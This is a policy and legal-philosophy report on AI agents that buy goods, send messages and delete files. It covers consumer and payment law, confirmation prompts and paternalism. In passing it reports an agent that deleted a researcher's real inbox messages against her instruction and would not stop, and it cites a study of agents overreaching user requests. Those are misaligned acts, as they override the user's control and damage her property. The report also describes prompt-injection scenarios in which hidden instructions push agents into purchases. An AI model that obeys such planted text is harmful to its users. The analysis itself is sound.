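British credit card users have another protection that doesn't depend on who clicked. Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* recommends paying by credit card for anything an AI agent recommends, because Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card company liable if the seller breaks the contract on an item that costs between £100 and £30,000. This helps if the shoes fall apart, but not if the user simply didn't want them, because a shop that delivers exactly what the agent ordered hasn't broken the contract.

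### Who pays for an unwanted purchase?

#### EU payment law

The main question for the bank is whether the customer authorised the payment. Under the 2015 directive, she authorised it if she consented in the way she had agreed with her bank, and she can consent before the payment. If her bank accepts mandates and the agent buys the shoes for €95 under one, the bank has done what she asked and owes her nothing if she later changes her mind about them.

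If the agent pays €180 because a check failed, she has a good argument that she never consented. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects her of fraud and reports this. She has up to 13 months to complain. The bank can't prove that she authorised the payment just by showing that somebody used her card details.

If someone misuses a lost or stolen card, the customer may have to pay up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if she was grossly negligent. But if the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, she normally pays nothing for an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. A bank that uses an exemption from that requirement to let agents make small purchases therefore takes on some of the risk.

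The difficult cases involve no mandate. Suppose the agent uses a card that the shop has saved, and an injected instruction makes it buy a gift card. The bank sees an ordinary payment from a familiar account. The user says she never consented, and the bank may reply that she gave the agent access to an account with a saved card. Courts would have to decide whether giving that access amounts to consent, or perhaps to gross negligence. A finding of gross negligence would be harsh on someone who used a popular product as its maker intended.

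The directive also lets a customer who approved a payment without knowing its exact amount ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks, if the payment was initiated by or through the shop and came to more than she could reasonably have expected. This suits advance approval well because it protects her when she had the least information. Setting a limit could weaken her claim, though, because if she approved anything up to €200, she could hardly call €190 unexpected.

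In its 2023 proposal for the new regulation, the European Commission wanted to let customers reclaim shop-initiated payments without having to show that the amount was surprising. Such a right would make it safer to let a shop charge a stored card. A customer could also abuse it by receiving the goods and then taking back the money, although the shop could still sue her for the price.

#### US payment law

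Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits customers' losses from unauthorised debit card payments and transfers from bank accounts. If a thief uses a customer's debit card, the customer normally bears no more than $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, and no more than $500 if she takes longer but reports the transfers within 60 days of her statement. Carelessness on her part doesn't raise these limits.

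The protection is much weaker if she gave someone the card. According to the official interpretation, a customer who lets a relative or co-worker use her card is fully liable if that person goes beyond her instructions, unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If she gives her brother the card to buy milk and he buys a television, the bank doesn't have to refund it.

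An AI agent that exceeds its instructions looks a lot like the brother, but the comparison isn't exact, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank could argue that the user gave her card to the company that runs the agent, or that the agent is just a tool and she made the transfer herself. Either way, she would bear the loss. She could then lose $2,000 if her agent misread a request, compared with $50 if she left her card on a bus.

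Prompt injection might be an exception. Under the official interpretation, a transfer is unauthorised if a criminal got the card or its details through fraud. In a prompt injection, the criminal never holds the card but directs an agent that does. It would be odd to protect customers from a thief who copies a card number but not from one who takes the same money by writing an instruction on a web page. Still, a bank could argue that the difference matters until a court or regulator settles the question.

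The ban on waivers in section 914 doesn't help the customer if the law counts the purchase as authorised. Credit cards have a separate $50 limit on liability, but it also depends on whether the person who used the card had the cardholder's authority.

The user can complain to the company that made the agent as well as to the bank. Google's terms for its Chrome agent and Anthropic's for Claude Code make her responsible for what the agent does, so she would probably have to show that the product was defective or that the terms were unfair.

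### Stopping a contract before it is concluded

The European Law Institute's interim report proposed that consumers should be able to stop a contract that their assistant is about to conclude. In its example, an app notifies the consumer and gives her a short time to react before the contract binds her. The institute preferred this to a "grace period" for cancelling afterwards, because many of these contracts already come with a right of withdrawal. For those that don't, it suggested reviewing the list of exceptions to that right.

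This has the same weakness as delayed sending, because the interim report treats a contract as binding if the consumer failed to stop it. A 4 a.m. notice about the shoes would therefore not help her unless the agent waited until she woke up, and by then the price might have risen again.

The European Law Institute adopted its final *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* in April 2025 as non-binding proposals for legislators. Its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises Article 6, under which suppliers must use "either a confirmation or objection model, or allow consumers to opt out entirely". Opting out could mean that the consumer can waive the check, which would fit an agent with a full-autonomy mode. It could also mean that she can stop the assistant from concluding contracts for her, which would not let her use it to buy without a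 check.

The interim report was firmer in one respect. It provisionally concluded that every digital assistant should have controls for halting a contract, limiting what the assistant can do and switching the assistant off. Suppliers would have to build in these controls, much as manufacturers have to meet product safety rules. But consumers wouldn't have to use them, so someone who ignored every notification would end up with roughly the same purchases as someone who had switched notifications off.

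The institute also changed its mind about who bears the risk when an assistant does something nobody anticipated. In 2023 it thought that the consumer should normally remain bound to the shop and seek compensation from the assistant's supplier. Under Article 22 of the final rules, an assistant's actions may not count as the consumer's if they depart from what one could reasonably expect. If an agent unexpectedly ordered 40 pairs of shoes, for example, the consumer could probably say that the order wasn't hers, instead of having to accept it and pursue the supplier.

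At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this is fair to shops. A shop that has packed 40 pairs may have had no way of knowing that something was wrong, though such a large order from a private customer might look suspicious. Tang also thought that some of the liability rules might burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Participants also discussed the opposing argument that suppliers are in the best position to prevent such mistakes. That seems right for an agent that misreads an instruction, since neither the shop nor the user can retrain it.

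### What regulators want from shopping agents

The European Commission began consulting in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, a planned update of EU consumer law. DECO's request for explicit consent was part of that debate. Dirk Staudenmayer, a Commission official, told the 2025 webinar that the European Law Institute's work would help make AI-assisted contracts legally certain, but he warned that some of its rules might impose overly rigid obligations. His comments suggest some reluctance to require agents to stop before every purchase, although they don't commit the Commission.

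The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's order button for ordinary purchases. The closest rule is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers subscriptions and free trials that renew automatically. Sellers must clearly disclose the main terms and get consumers' "express informed consent" before charging them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent.

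That case didn't involve AI agents, but the same words could lead to disputes over what agents sign up for. If an agent starts a free trial, the seller may have disclosed the renewal price only to software. The user could argue that she never gave informed consent, and the seller could reply that she chose to let the agent handle it. Asking her before the trial starts would avoid the dispute.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has addressed shopping agents most directly. Its March guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that a business answers for an agent as it would for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance is mainly about businesses that use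 agents to deal with customers, for example to process refunds, but a company that sells a shopping agent must also treat its customers fairly.

On the same day, the CMA published *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper with a case study of an agent that manages someone's shopping, subscriptions and everyday finances. The agent can switch providers, cancel subscriptions and buy things within limits the user has set. The CMA suggests safeguards that include "mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions" and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. It calls these safeguards illustrative and argues against sweeping regulation.

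The CMA doesn't define "high-risk", but the agent it imagines also alerts the user before "high-impact or irreversible decisions". A cheap pair of shoes with a right of return probably wouldn't count, while a two-year broadband contract might. The CMA also doesn't specify whether "mandatory" means only that the company must build the confirmation into its agent, or also that the user can't switch it off.

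## How closely does an unremovable confirmation resemble an unwaivable right?

A confirmation that users cannot switch off and an unwaivable consumer right both stop people from giving up a protection before they know when they will need it. But the right usually moves a loss from the buyer to a company, while the confirmation only gives the buyer a chance to avoid the loss, and can make it harder for her to complain afterwards. The European Commission also treated the two differently in November 2026, when it proposed letting consumers switch off most purchase confirmations while keeping all their consumer rights.

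### The argument from consumer law

A borrower can't give up her right to notice of a sale when she takes out a car loan, but she can after she defaults. A Cowork user can't approve all permanent deletions in advance, but she can approve a particular one when Claude asks. Both rules prevent people from giving blanket consent before they know the particulars, but let them consent once they do. The reasons for the car loan rule should therefore also support the confirmation.

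Users of agents often know even less about what they are buying than people who sign away consumer rights. Someone who gives up the right to return a kettle at least knows which kettle she is buying, from whom and for how much. A user who switches confirmations off may know none of this, depending on how specific her request is. If she tells the agent to buy the same coffee from the same shop every month for at most €12, she will learn almost nothing new from a confirmation.

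The law also lets people give someone else general authority over some of their decisions. A woman can sign a power of attorney that lets her brother manage her money without asking her before each payment. This may be a closer parallel to full-autonomy mode than a waiver of consumer rights, because she is delegating decisions rather than giving up a claim. However, her brother owes her legal duties, and she can sue him if he ignores them. Lawyers are still debating whether such duties apply to AI agents that make purchases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*.

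Consumer rights also interfere less with what people want to do than confirmations do. The right to return a kettle doesn't delay the purchase, and a buyer who likes the kettle keeps it, whereas a confirmation holds up the purchase until she answers, and by then she may have lost the deal. Claude in Chrome's ban on purchases doesn't fit the argument at all, since the user can't approve a purchase even when she knows every detail.

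Even where the two rules look alike, the reasons for them may differ. Lawmakers often ban waivers because companies profit from them and would press every customer to sign. With agents, the user usually wants to skip the confirmation and the company insists on it. She also chooses the full-autonomy mode herself, so there is less worry that she agreed to something she hadn't read. Misjudgement and harm to others are better reasons for both rules. A user can't foresee which email will contain a hidden instruction, and the other people affected haven't agreed to her choice.

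Legal scholars don't seem to have made or rejected this comparison in 2025 or 2026, though some have come close. *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* (Twigg-Flesner, 2025) asks how digital assistants would affect consumers' autonomy and recommends the European Law Institute's model rules as a template for the UK. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) examines the Commission's new proposal but leaves its effect on AI agents for later.

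### What the Commission would let people waive

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It isn't law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position by the next day, when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared. Article 26 would cover software that can conclude contracts for a consumer without human intervention, except in financial services. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's summary, consumers would have to choose when they first use the agent whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set (such as a maximum price), or none. They could change their choice at any time.

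The proposal's preamble adds that using an agent doesn't waive any consumer rights, even if the consumer chooses no confirmations. A user whose agent buys a kettle overnight could therefore still return it, and she couldn't waive that right. The Commission would presumably have made confirmations mandatory too if it thought the reasons for mandatory rights applied equally to them. It may have considered confirmations less important because buyers can undo most bad orders, though not purchases of concert tickets.

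The proposal makes an exception when the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller. The agent must then disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting she has chosen. The analogy with consumer rights is strongest here, because the company profits if the user waives the confirmation. A provider that earns 3% on a €95 pair of shoes makes €2.85 if the agent buys them and nothing if the user says no. In 2023 the European Law Institute considered full and clear disclosure a workable answer to such conflicts. The Commission would add a confirmation, perhaps because a user who has switched off all questions is unlikely to read a notice in time.

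It is unclear how many agents the exception would cover. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that the law firm Bristows is unsure whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as payment for proposing the contract, and whether a retailer's own agent has a conflict of interest. If the exception is read broadly, many free shopping agents would have to ask before nearly every purchase, and users who didn't want to be asked might have to pay for an agent that takes no commission.

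### A pause or a remedy

The table compares Cowork's deletion prompt with the confirmation the Commission proposes for conflicts of interest and with the EU's 14-day right to return goods.

| | Cowork's deletion prompt | Proposed confirmation for conflicts of interest | EU right to return goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Company policy | EU regulation, if adopted | EU directive |
| Who can withdraw it | Anthropic | EU lawmakers | EU lawmakers |
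| Main danger | Mistaken or injected deletions | A provider that favours whoever pays it | Goods the buyer couldn't inspect |
| What the user gets | A pause | Disclosure and a pause | Her money back |
| If the company ignores it | Perhaps a claim for a faulty service | A breach of the law on unfair practices | A refund she can enforce |

A user who relies on a company's confirmation has little protection if the company decides to weaken or remove it. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic relaxed its ban on permanent deletions in Chrome and made Claude Code's deletion prompt removable, without needing anyone else's agreement. By contrast, only new legislation could lift the EU's ban on waiving the right of withdrawal.

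If Cowork permanently deleted a user's files without asking, she would also need a legal basis for a claim. The European Law Institute suggests that she could seek redress under her contract with the assistant's supplier for actions that neither of them expected. Anthropic's statement that Claude always asks before such deletions could help her, because it describes how the service is supposed to work. But compensation wouldn't bring back the files, so a working confirmation would have protected her better than the claim.

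### Who takes the blame?

As of 23 October 2026, Anthropic told Cowork users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including purchases, messages and scheduled tasks. A US appeals court took a similar view in August, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. William Fry reports that the court held, on the record before it, that under the federal computer misuse law the user who directs a shopping agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems.

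A confirmation at least gives the user some control over actions she will have to answer for. In 2023, the European Law Institute attributed the legal effects of an assistant's actions to the consumer and argued that suppliers must therefore design the assistant so that she keeps ultimate control.

But clicking "Allow" can also weaken her position against the shop. Section 10 of the US model law on electronic transactions protects her from her own mistakes only if the system gave her no chance to correct them. The Future of Privacy Forum advises companies to consider confirmation prompts partly because a user who has had that chance is less likely to be able to void the purchase. A company can't get the same result by changing its terms. The Forum adds that courts might not enforce terms that make the user responsible for everything.

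Suppose buyers place 100 mistaken orders of $40 each. If they can void any order they report promptly, and they notice 90 in time, they lose $400. Now suppose the shop adds a confirmation screen, and confirming an order ends that right. If buyers catch half of the mistakes on the screen, they lose $2,000 on the other 50, so they are worse off than without the screen. In the EU, buyers can still return most goods after confirming an order. If they caught 50 mistakes on the screen and noticed 90% of the other 50 in time, they would return 45 orders and lose €200 on the remaining five, at €40 each. The numbers are invented, but a confirmation is clearly much better as an addition to a legal right than as a replacement for one.

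A retailer with its own shopping assistant may therefore have a selfish reason to refuse to let users waive confirmations. A user who had switched them off might later argue that the assistant gave her no chance to correct her mistake, and that switching them off can't count against her because no agreement can change section 10. The retailer would reply that she was offered the chance and declined it.

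Section 10 may not help a buyer whose own independent agent makes the mistake. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says I Agree, Who's Consenting* takes the more favourable view that she is bound only if the agent had authority enforceable against third parties and the ordering process followed certain steps, including giving her a chance to review, correct and confirm. On that view, an order placed without any confirmation might not bind her.

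A click should count against the user only for what the agent told her in the question. If the agent asks "Place this order for $38?" and doesn't mention that the order is for ten cartons of milk, her "yes" shouldn't count as approval of the quantity. Companies would then have a reason to write specific questions, because a vague one would protect neither them nor the user.

### Three ways to limit a waiver

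AI agents have versions of three rules that lawmakers can apply to waivers: refusing them altogether, accepting them only once the person knows what she is giving up, and accepting them in advance if she completes a demanding formality.

Cowork refuses to let users waive its deletion prompt in advance, so the prompt appears even if the user's request already told Claude to delete the files. Claude Code's auto mode is closer to the rule on car loans, since an approval counts only if the user names the action and what makes it dangerous. Claude Code's deletion prompt can be waived through a formality, which is setting a variable that removes it.

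The dialog that asks users to accept responsibility before they first enter Claude Code's full-autonomy mode is also a waiver, but a weak one. As of 24 November 2026, Claude Code saved the answer and skipped the dialog in later sessions. An organisation could also record the acceptance for its staff, so the person running the agent might never have seen the warning. Completing the dialog was about as easy as filling in the printed waiver forms that American home lenders aren't allowed to use.

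For purchases of goods that the buyer can return, a formality makes the most sense. A well-designed one would:

- have the user enter the limits herself, including the shops or kinds of goods, the most the agent may spend per order and per month, and an end date
- tell her what she could lose, and check that she understands it by asking, for example, whether she could return a concert ticket bought by mistake
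- take place on a screen that the agent can't operate, so that a hidden instruction can't complete it
- give her a record of her choice and an easy way to cancel it

The Commission's proposal already includes part of this. According to CIOtrends, consumers would have to make an active choice, could limit it by price or duration, and would receive a lasting record of it. Tech Policy Press describes another possible record, a digital credential in the EU's planned identity wallet showing that an agent may spend up to €100 for someone.

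The formality for switching off confirmations has to be short enough to be worth completing. If it takes two minutes and each confirmation takes 18 seconds, completing it saves the user time from the seventh purchase on. The agent should still ask her before buying something she can't return or something that earns the agent's provider a commission.

Messages suit the car-loan rule better. The harm depends on the recipient and the wording, which the user usually can't know in advance. But she doesn't have to approve each message separately, since the agent could draft forty replies and let her read and release them together. For routine replies to regular contacts, a formality that lists those contacts might be enough, provided the agent asks again when it has read something from a stranger.

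With deletions, it matters whose files they are. If a folder of old downloads also contains tax documents belonging to the user's sister, the agent should ask before deleting it in every mode. Ideally the sister should agree too, just as both spouses must sign a waiver of the right to cancel a loan on their home. This would be hard to enforce, because the agent may not be able to tell that the documents are hers.

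### Business users

Consumer law mostly lets businesses make their own arrangements. Article 26 would apply only to agents offered to consumers. A restaurant can already agree with its wholesaler to skip the correction step in online orders. If AI companies followed this pattern, they would let business customers switch off confirmations that consumers have to keep.

In practice, business accounts often come with more restrictions. An employer can block Claude Code's full-autonomy mode or require confirmation for a connector, so an employee may have less freedom at work than at home. The employer bears most of the loss if the agent deletes a customer database, so it is reasonable that the employer decides whether to waive a confirmation. But employers can't waive some confirmations either. Snowflake doesn't let administrators remove confirmations for its most sensitive tools, and Anthropic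 describes no business exception to Cowork's deletion prompt.

Prompt injection may justify this strictness. A large company's ability to negotiate with its suppliers doesn't protect it from a stranger who hides instructions in an invoice. The company's files may also contain information about customers, who have not agreed to waive the protection.

A uniform rule also removes the need to decide who counts as a consumer. A self-employed baker who keeps her accounts and her holiday photos in the same folder gets the same deletion prompt for both. The European Law Institute's project *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, due to run until March 2027, will cover both business and consumer contracts, so it may have to address which confirmations businesses can give up.

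### Deleting your own files

The comparison with consumer law is weakest when a user has an agent delete her own files. There is no seller, and nobody profits if she waives the confirmation. People can legally throw away their own photographs without being asked to confirm it. Yet Anthropic makes its firmest promise in Cowork about permanent deletion. For purchases, where the comparison works better, Anthropic only advises users to switch to a stricter mode.

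One could reply that the agent, not the user, deletes the files, and it may delete the wrong ones. Someone who hires a firm to clear out her garage wants the rubbish gone, but not the wedding album on the shelf. If the firm carelessly takes the album, she can normally claim compensation. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for what Claude deletes, so a user who lost files this way would find it harder to bring a similar claim. The confirmation partly makes up for this by giving the user a chance to save the files.

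This reply works only if the user has reason to doubt that the agent has the right files. If she has just checked the folder and keeps a copy on an external drive, the confirmation does not help her. Consumer law stops even careful people from waiving certain rights, partly to keep waivers from becoming routine for everyone else. Nobody else needs that protection when she deletes her own downloads, so the case for refusing her waiver has to rest on her own interests.

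## Is it paternalistic to refuse the user's waiver?

Refusing the waiver is paternalistic if the company's only reason is the user's own good. Refusal is therefore hard to defend for small purchases and for files that matter only to the user, but easier to defend for messages, because they reach people who never agreed to the risk.

### What counts as paternalism

In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism roughly as interfering with people's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to their own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. One of his examples is a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. His later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism*, has three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because it believes this will make her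 better off or promote her interests or values.

*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism broadly, so that interfering with a person's decision-making is enough. This describes a fixed confirmation better than a definition that requires interference with liberty, because the user decided not to be asked and the agent makes her decide again. It isn't obvious that the confirmation interferes with her liberty, since she can click "Allow" and the agent will go ahead.

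Only users who want to switch off confirmations can complain that mandatory ones are paternalistic towards them. Other users want the agent to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. A confirmation step built into the program would have enforced her own wish, so it wouldn't have been paternalistic towards her.

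Companies also have reasons of their own, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity. If any such reason were enough to make a rule non-paternalistic, hardly any rule would be paternalistic. Dworkin found similar reasoning very dubious when the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a helmet law on the ground that reckless riders might end up living at public expense. A better test is whether the company would still have a good reason for the confirmation if the user's own welfare didn't count.

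Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge whom nobody can warn because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the danger, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) limits soft paternalism to choices that people haven't made "in a substantially voluntary way". That seems a fair standard for software, where almost nobody reads the whole warning but many people understand the gist.

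### The objection

Suppose a user wants an agent to empty her folder of old downloads overnight, but the company that provides the agent won't let her switch off the confirmation for deletions. Deleting the files is legal. She is a competent adult and has read that an agent running without approvals can delete the wrong files. The computer holds only her files, so she alone would bear any loss.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg would probably have taken her side. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes his remark that a life someone risks by his own rashness "belongs to him and to no one else", so he must decide what to do with it where other people's interests aren't directly involved. If she may risk her life on a mountain, it is odd to stop her from risking her downloads. The paper adds that this sovereignty includes the power to waive or transfer almost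 any of one's autonomy rights. So when a company refuses her waiver, it protects her right to say no to a deletion but denies her the power to give up that right.

Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill that would support her. The first is that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else does, so those who interfere for their good will often interfere wrongly. Here, the user knows whether the downloads matter, and the company doesn't. This argument could fail if confirmations turned out to do much more good than harm. The second is that being able to choose is good in itself, however unwise the choice, because it is part of being an independent person. A company can't answer this argument by showing that confirmations save files, because the argument doesn't depend on results.

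Some writers on AI ethics see confirmations as a way of respecting autonomy. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, lists "confirmation seeking" under autonomy preservation. That makes sense for a user who hasn't said what she wants. If she has said that she doesn't want to be asked, asking anyway respects her autonomy only if there is doubt about whether the agent is acting on her wishes.

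### Is the action hers at all?

It is often unclear whether the user chose a deletion, because the agent may have misread her request or obeyed a hidden instruction. If it did, stopping the agent doesn't override her will, just as a bank doesn't override a customer's will when it queries a forged cheque. On this view, a confirmation is at most soft paternalism, since the agent does what the user says once she answers.

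The user can reply that she already knows about the bridge. Most of us let climbers risk a fall they don't want, and the user has likewise chosen to risk a wrong deletion by running an agent that sometimes makes one. A soft paternalist could check once, when the user changes the setting, that she understands the risk. Checking again at every deletion is harder to justify.

Her reply is strongest for ordinary mistakes, because she can learn from experience how often her agent makes them. With prompt injection, she can learn little from experience about what the next attacker will try, so she can't learn from a warning how much she is risking. But people often accept risks of unknown size, for example when they lend someone a car.

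The company's argument also gets weaker as agents improve. If one deletion in 100 isn't what the user wanted, the agent asks her 99 unnecessary questions for each one that could reveal a problem. If the rate is one in 10,000, it asks 9,999 unnecessary questions. Error rates in OpenAI's tests fell sharply from one model to the next, though attacks remain a bigger threat in modes that run without a classifier. A company that relies on this argument should publish the error rate at which it would let users switch the confirmation off.

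Some evidence also suggests that confirmations are a poor way to find out what people want. In an experiment by Yan, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, and another relied on a model to review them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

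The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group approving everything, and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. Its 35 members had written 140 rules, four each. The agent had 245 chances to overreach in this group and succeeded 148 times. In 133 of those cases, the user had been asked and had said yes.

An action can go beyond the original request without going against the user's wishes, so perhaps some users were happy with the extra action. In that case, the confirmation did its job. But if they approved without thinking, the click doesn't show that they chose the action. The people who approved every action did better, so confirmations have some use. The three designs differed in several ways, and Yan doesn't claim to know which difference mattered.

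Dworkin's encyclopedia entry also distinguishes weak paternalists, who interfere only when people choose means likely to defeat their own ends, from strong paternalists, who also override the ends themselves. Even a weak paternalist can defend asking the user to confirm a deletion if she wants her family photos kept and is about to lose them through the agent's mistake. But if she would rather lose a few photos than be interrupted every evening, only a strong paternalist can defend asking her.

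### People who waived nothing

Mill allowed interference to prevent harm to others, and protecting other people isn't paternalism. A landlord who gets a threatening email from the agent, or a user's sister whose tax documents it deletes from a shared folder, didn't switch off any approvals. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, compares personal autonomy to national sovereignty, which ends at the border.

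However, people send rash emails every day, and their mail programs don't make them confirm each one. If harm to recipients were enough to justify a confirmation, it would justify one for human senders too. But an email sent by an agent may not really come from the user. A landlord, for example, may read it as his tenant's word and act on it, when a stranger or a confused program wrote it. That is a good reason to ask before sending messages that could mislead someone about something important.

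One person's waiver may also make agents more dangerous for everyone else. Attackers have more reason to hide instructions on a web page if thousands of visiting agents will carry them out without asking the user. Most users might therefore want the confirmation to be mandatory for everyone, even though each would prefer to switch off her own. Dworkin discusses a similar case, limits on working hours. Workers who want a shorter week may need the law to hold all of them to it, and he wouldn't call that paternalism, because the law helps them get what they want. This argument is speculative, since we don't know how much attackers respond to the number of unprotected agents. It also applies mainly to payments and messages, because an attacker gains little by deleting someone's photos.

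None of this covers files that only the user needs.

### A company's right not to help

The company might say that it requires confirmation because it doesn't want its agent to delete things without asking, not because it wants to protect the user. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives a similar defense of unconscionability, the contract law doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract. Critics call this paternalistic, because the weaker party agreed to the terms. Shiffrin replies that the court can refuse because it doesn't want to help someone carry out an exploitative plan, without second-guessing the weaker party's decision.

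A company can have scruples, just as a person can. Someone who lends out his van can insist that drivers wear a seat belt without having to show that the borrower is incompetent. The user has a right to empty her folder, but that doesn't entitle her to Anthropic's help, and she can delete the files herself in a minute.

Still, the comparison with Shiffrin is loose. In her cases, one person takes advantage of another, and a court that helped him would share in the wrong. Nobody wrongs anybody when a user deletes her own downloads, so the company would have to say what it objects to. If it objects that she might regret the deletion, it is again appealing to her welfare, which this argument was meant to avoid.

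Companies also weaken this argument when their terms make users responsible for what the agent does. A company that treats a deletion as entirely the user's act can't easily say it refuses the waiver because the deletion would be its own act. If it took on some of the responsibility, for instance by compensating users for files the agent wrongly deletes, it would have an ordinary business reason to insist on a confirmation, much as an insurer may insist on a smoke alarm.

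The argument does show that companies have a right to sell an agent that always asks for confirmation. But a company that relies on this argument shouldn't also advertise the confirmation as protection for users who have asked not to see it.

### Giving up a right and declining to use it

Feinberg argued in a 1977 lecture that a person with an inalienable right to life can still choose to die, because waiving a right is different from relinquishing it. If she invites a stranger onto her land, she waives her right to keep him out, but she still has the right and can use it tomorrow. If she relinquished it, she could never exclude anyone again. On this reading of "inalienable", she can't get rid of the right, but she can decide when to use it.

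Even if a user's right to refuse an agent's actions were inalienable in this sense, she could still switch confirmations off, because she keeps the right as long as she can switch them back on. Every full-autonomy mode described in this report lets her do that. So a company can't justify mandatory confirmations just by saying that control over one's agent is too important to give up.

A company that refuses even a temporary waiver has to treat the confirmation as what Feinberg calls a mandatory right, one that its holder must exercise. His example is a child's right to education, which is also a duty to attend school. He finds the idea reasonable for children and demeaning for adults. A fixed confirmation is only partly mandatory, though, because the user has to answer the question but can choose her answer.

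Another of Feinberg's examples makes the company's case look stronger. A man locks himself in a room and throws away the key, after arranging for someone to come by every morning at nine. If he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait 23 hours. He still has his right to liberty, but he can't exercise it until then. A user who switches confirmations off and goes to bed is in much the same position, because the agent will have sent the emails by the time she can change the setting in the morning.

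Mill trusted people's judgement about their own interests when it came from present experience and they could reverse the decision if experience showed it was wrong. He made an exception for people who try to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them at some distant time. Approving an email before anyone has written it comes close to failing both of Mill's conditions, while approving the deletion of a folder the user looked through this afternoon fails only the second.

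Feinberg also considers an extreme view on which people can give up any right, provided they do so voluntarily. He notes that even on this view, the state might always refuse to recognise such a choice, because it may have no reliable way to tell whether it was voluntary. Companies have the same problem, since they see only a click. But Feinberg is discussing people who sell themselves into slavery, and it is natural to suspect that something has gone wrong when someone does that, but not when a user wants fewer prompts.

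### Regret and second thoughts

Anthony Kronman, a law professor at Yale, argued in 1983 that the supposedly paternalistic rules of contract law don't all have the same justification. He defended some mandatory warranties as efficient and fair. He argued that the ban on selling oneself into slavery protects a person's integrity, and that cooling-off periods protect people from decisions they make when their judgement is poor.

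A cooling-off period fits an agent's settings best. A user may switch confirmations off in annoyance after repeated false alarms. A cooling-off period would delay the change, for example until the next morning, without making her confirm every deletion for as long as she uses the product. Dworkin reaches a similar conclusion even about suicide. He thinks rational people would accept an enforced waiting period, but he sees no reason for them to accept an absolute ban.

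He does think that rational people might take out a kind of insurance against their own decisions when those decisions are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. A decision must have all three features. Taking up chess may be hard to reverse, since a good player won't easily stop, but it won't ruin anyone's life. Most permanent deletions are also hard to reverse but won't ruin anyone's life.

Users could also choose this protection individually. Odysseus ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, and they did him no wrong by obeying the first order. An agent could let a user lock her confirmations on for a month, so that she couldn't switch them off in a moment of poor judgment. This would protect her as well as a fixed confirmation does, but by her own choice.

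Kennedy, an American legal scholar, is much less troubled by paternalism. He bases it on empathy or love, and rejects the idea that it requires some incapacity in the person it protects. That may be right between friends. A friend who hides your phone the night after a break-up knows you and what you're likely to write. But an AI company that requires confirmations applies one rule to millions of strangers, including people who have backups of what they're deleting.

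### What the confirmations cost

A confirmation takes seconds to answer, but it can hold up an unattended agent for hours. If an agent starts at 11 p.m., stops with a question at 11:20 and waits until its user wakes up at 7 a.m., she loses seven hours and 40 minutes of work. Much of this delay is avoidable, since the agent can often finish everything else and leave its questions for the morning. That doesn't help if later steps depend on the answer, or if she wanted the agent to catch a discount at 4 a.m.

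Yan's results suggest that switching to standing rules saves people who are at their screens less time than one might expect. The rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 over the simulated day, but the total time people spent, including time setting the rules, wasn't reliably lower.

Disabled users who work with a screen reader, an eye tracker or a single switch may need much longer to read and answer a prompt. If each prompt takes them 90 seconds instead of 18, it costs them 50 cents instead of 10, valuing their time at $20 an hour. With the error and detection rates assumed earlier, a confirmation is then worth it only for purchases above $100, compared with $20 for other users. These times are invented, and companies should measure the real ones with disabled users.

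A confirmation is still better for her than the alternatives some products use. In a hand-off, she has to operate the shop's payment page herself, which may be what she wanted the agent to do for her. If the agent won't buy anything at all, she may have to ask a relative and lose some privacy and independence. Companies that want to be strict about payments should therefore let users like her confirm in a way that works for them.

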